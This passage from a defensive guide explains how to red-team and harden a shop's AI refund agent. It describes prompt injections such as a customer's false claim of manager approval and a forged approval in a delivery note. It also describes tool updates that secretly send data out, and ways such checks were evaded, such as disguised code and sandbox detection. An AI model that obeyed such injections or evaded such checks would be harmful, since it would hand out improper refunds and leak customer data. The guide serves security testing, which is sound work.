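The scanner's error rates are uncertain too. Two false alarms among 50 benign tasks are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. If 5% of skills are malicious, 90% of the flags would be correct at the low end of that range and 25% at the high end. Truong-Le and colleagues got much worse results from other scanners on their own test set. A version of Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct at the same 5% rate. The shop should therefore test its scanner on skills it has already checked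 by hand.

The 12% would also be wrong if the shop got its 20 skills from a few publishers. Two publishers were responsible for most of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub, so skills from the same publisher can be malicious or safe together.

Rejecting every flagged skill would be simple, but it would exclude skills from many popular repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues found at least one flagged skill in 268 of 528 repositories with more than 1,000 stars. For most flags, it makes sense for someone to read the flagged passage before the shop decides whether to reject the skill.

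### The order of work

The shop can combine the two methods in this order:

1. Scan the skill, tool descriptions and prompt before running anything.
2. Restrict permissions. If the shop is going to take away a tool anyway, it should do so before paying for attacks that use it.
3. Attack the agent as configured, and run the legitimate tasks.
4. Repair the causes of the breaks.
5. Attack again, using the old attacks and new ones developed against the repaired agent.

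The new attacks in step 5 are essential because defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks on such defences succeeded in up to 50% of 40 especially vulnerable AgentDojo cases.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) supports rerunning the old attacks as well. It examined 15 silent failures in a working agent system, none of which the system's existing audit would have fully prevented. Checks added afterwards would have substantially blocked 13 of the 15 from recurring. Twelve of the original misses involved a kind of problem that nobody had thought to check. The failures were mostly operational faults, but saved attacks on the refund agent would probably also catch repeats of known problems and miss kinds that nobody has thought to test.

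Step 5 also has to check whether the repair made anything worse. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, found that every single-turn defence increased the attack success rate in at least one setting. It also recommends attacks that span several messages, because single-turn results did not predict multi-turn results for any of the six models it tested. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that several defences made agents more susceptible to indirect injection, which it attributes to distraction.

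### Rewording, retraining and removing authority

Rewording the prompt takes minutes and works with any model, but it can also change how well an agent does its ordinary work. The bracketed instructions that Nguyen and colleagues tested raised ordinary task performance by as much as 42.4 percentage points (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and lowered it by as much as 16.9 (Gemma 3 12B).

Nguyen and colleagues compared two Llama models with Meta-SecAlign, a version of each retrained to resist injections. Attacks succeeded in 11.5% of runs on the smaller retrained model, down from 25.8% on the original, and in 7.8% on the larger one, down from 29.6%.

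*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on its own mistakes. The researchers add injections to records of completed tasks and sample what the agent does next. A stronger model then explains why the correct action is better than the unsafe ones, and the agent trains on these explanations and the correct actions. On AgentDojo, this reduced Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 16.97% to 1.05%. An adaptive attack on another benchmark still succeeded almost 20% of the time against agents trained this way, compared with more than 60% against Meta-SecAlign.

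An injection that looks like part of the task is a harder test. In a medical example from *SecPO* (2026), an injection proposed a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Meta-SecAlign accepted it, while a model trained with the paper's method gave the correct diagnosis. A forged approval in a delivery note tests the refund agent in the same way.

The bracketed instructions and this kind of retraining don't address the shop's main attacker, a customer who lies in the chat about a manager's approval. Both teach the agent to follow the user, who in this case is the attacker, and to ignore instructions from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues state that they do not treat the user as an attacker. The shop also can't retrain a model whose weights it doesn't have.

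Nguyen and colleagues adapted two systems that restrict an agent's authority by checking its commands against a policy derived from the user's task. Neither measurably reduced attack success. One of them, Progent, was associated with a rise in attack success from 6.5% to 27.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also cut completed tasks by roughly two thirds or more on three of the four models with task results.

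That finding probably doesn't apply to the refund agent. The agents in the experiment had one tool that could run almost any command, which makes it hard to block harmful commands while permitting useful ones. The judge also had instructions to count any sign that an agent was following an injection, so a blocked attempt could still count as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own command-line versions of the two systems.

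The shop's tools are much narrower. The payment system can refuse any refund that takes the total refunded on an order above 100 dollars unless the ticket system holds a manager's approval. The order lookup can return only the logged-in customer's records, so the agent never reads customer B's address while talking to customer A. With these changes, the shop no longer depends on the model for either rule, whatever an attacker writes. Someone still has to test the checks, including the login and the approval field. The shop can then use reworded and repeated attacks to test rules that are hard to enforce in code, such as a ban on promising refunds.

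### What should trigger a new test

A result applies to the versions the shop tested, and a tool can change after approval. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) installed harmless tools, such as one that tidies text, in seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They then updated each tool so that it still did its job but also did something harmful, such as sending a fake password to the researchers' server. The frameworks ran the new code under the permissions they had given the old code. The attack succeeded in 97.6% of tasks, and the agents completed 95.9% of the users' own tasks.

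The harmful step ran inside the tool, so the model never received a hostile instruction to refuse. An update to the label-printing tool could copy customers' addresses in the same way, even if the refund agent had resisted every prompt injection.

The researchers also added a code review before a tool's first use. It withheld every tool that performed the harmful step in its own code from the start, but it did not examine updates. They then tested several ways of checking the updates:

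| Check on the update | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparing the new file with the old one | No similarity threshold blocked all the attacks and allowed all the legitimate updates |
| Review by a language model | Blocked 98.3% of malicious updates in readable code, but 6.7% after a program had disguised the code |
| Running the tool in a sandbox | Detected all 30 malicious versions in the main test and raised no false alarms on 30 harmless ones, but missed a separate variant that recognised the sandbox |

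The sandbox took about 113 seconds per check on long documents, compared with 18 seconds for an earlier code review.

Kan and colleagues conclude that approval should apply to the exact code someone examined, not to the tool's name. The shop can record a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the tool's files, and block the tool when the hash changes. The hash doesn't show whether a change is harmful, and this policy delays useful fixes until someone has reviewed them. If the tool runs on the label company's own server, the shop can't hash the code and can only limit the data that the tool receives.

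Other changes also require new tests:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model | All attacks and legitimate tasks, with and without the protective wording |
| System prompt or rules | The prompt audit, all attacks and legitimate tasks |
| Tool or skill version | The scan, a sandbox run, and every scenario that uses the tool or skill |
| Agent framework or permissions | A check of the configuration, then all attacks, including new ones |

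The last row matters even if old attacks stop working. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in one framework and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same models. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) still worked. This doesn't show that Claude Code and Codex CLI are safer, because an attacker could develop attacks for them.

A provider may also update a hosted model without renaming it. The shop should use a fixed version if the provider offers one, and otherwise run a small set of saved attacks at regular intervals.

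### What a report must state

For someone else to use a result about the refund agent, the report must state:

- the exact rules, and the success condition for each one
- the versions of the model, framework, prompt, tools and skills, with hashes where possible
- the agent's permissions, and whether the test used the live shop or a copy
- where the attacker could write, what the attacker knew, and how many attempts and how much feedback the attacker had
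- the source of the attacks, and whether the tester revised them against this agent
- the number of scenarios, attempts and breaks, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated attempts
- the limits on steps, time and cost, and the number of runs that ended early or never delivered the attack
- how the tester decided what was a break, and the measured error rate of any model judge
- the number of forbidden attempts that other parts of the system blocked
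- the results on legitimate tasks, including needless refusals
- for a scan, the scanner's version, the files it covered, its threshold for a flag, and its error rates on labelled examples

*INFUSE* shows how much these details can matter. Its model judge found that attacks compromised GPT-5.4 in 12.6% of runs, while its fixed checks found evidence of success in 19.6%. In a human-labelled sample, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had followed the injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of all 19 models, at 3.2%, but the benchmark's cost limit had cut its runs short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating that figure as evidence of robustness.
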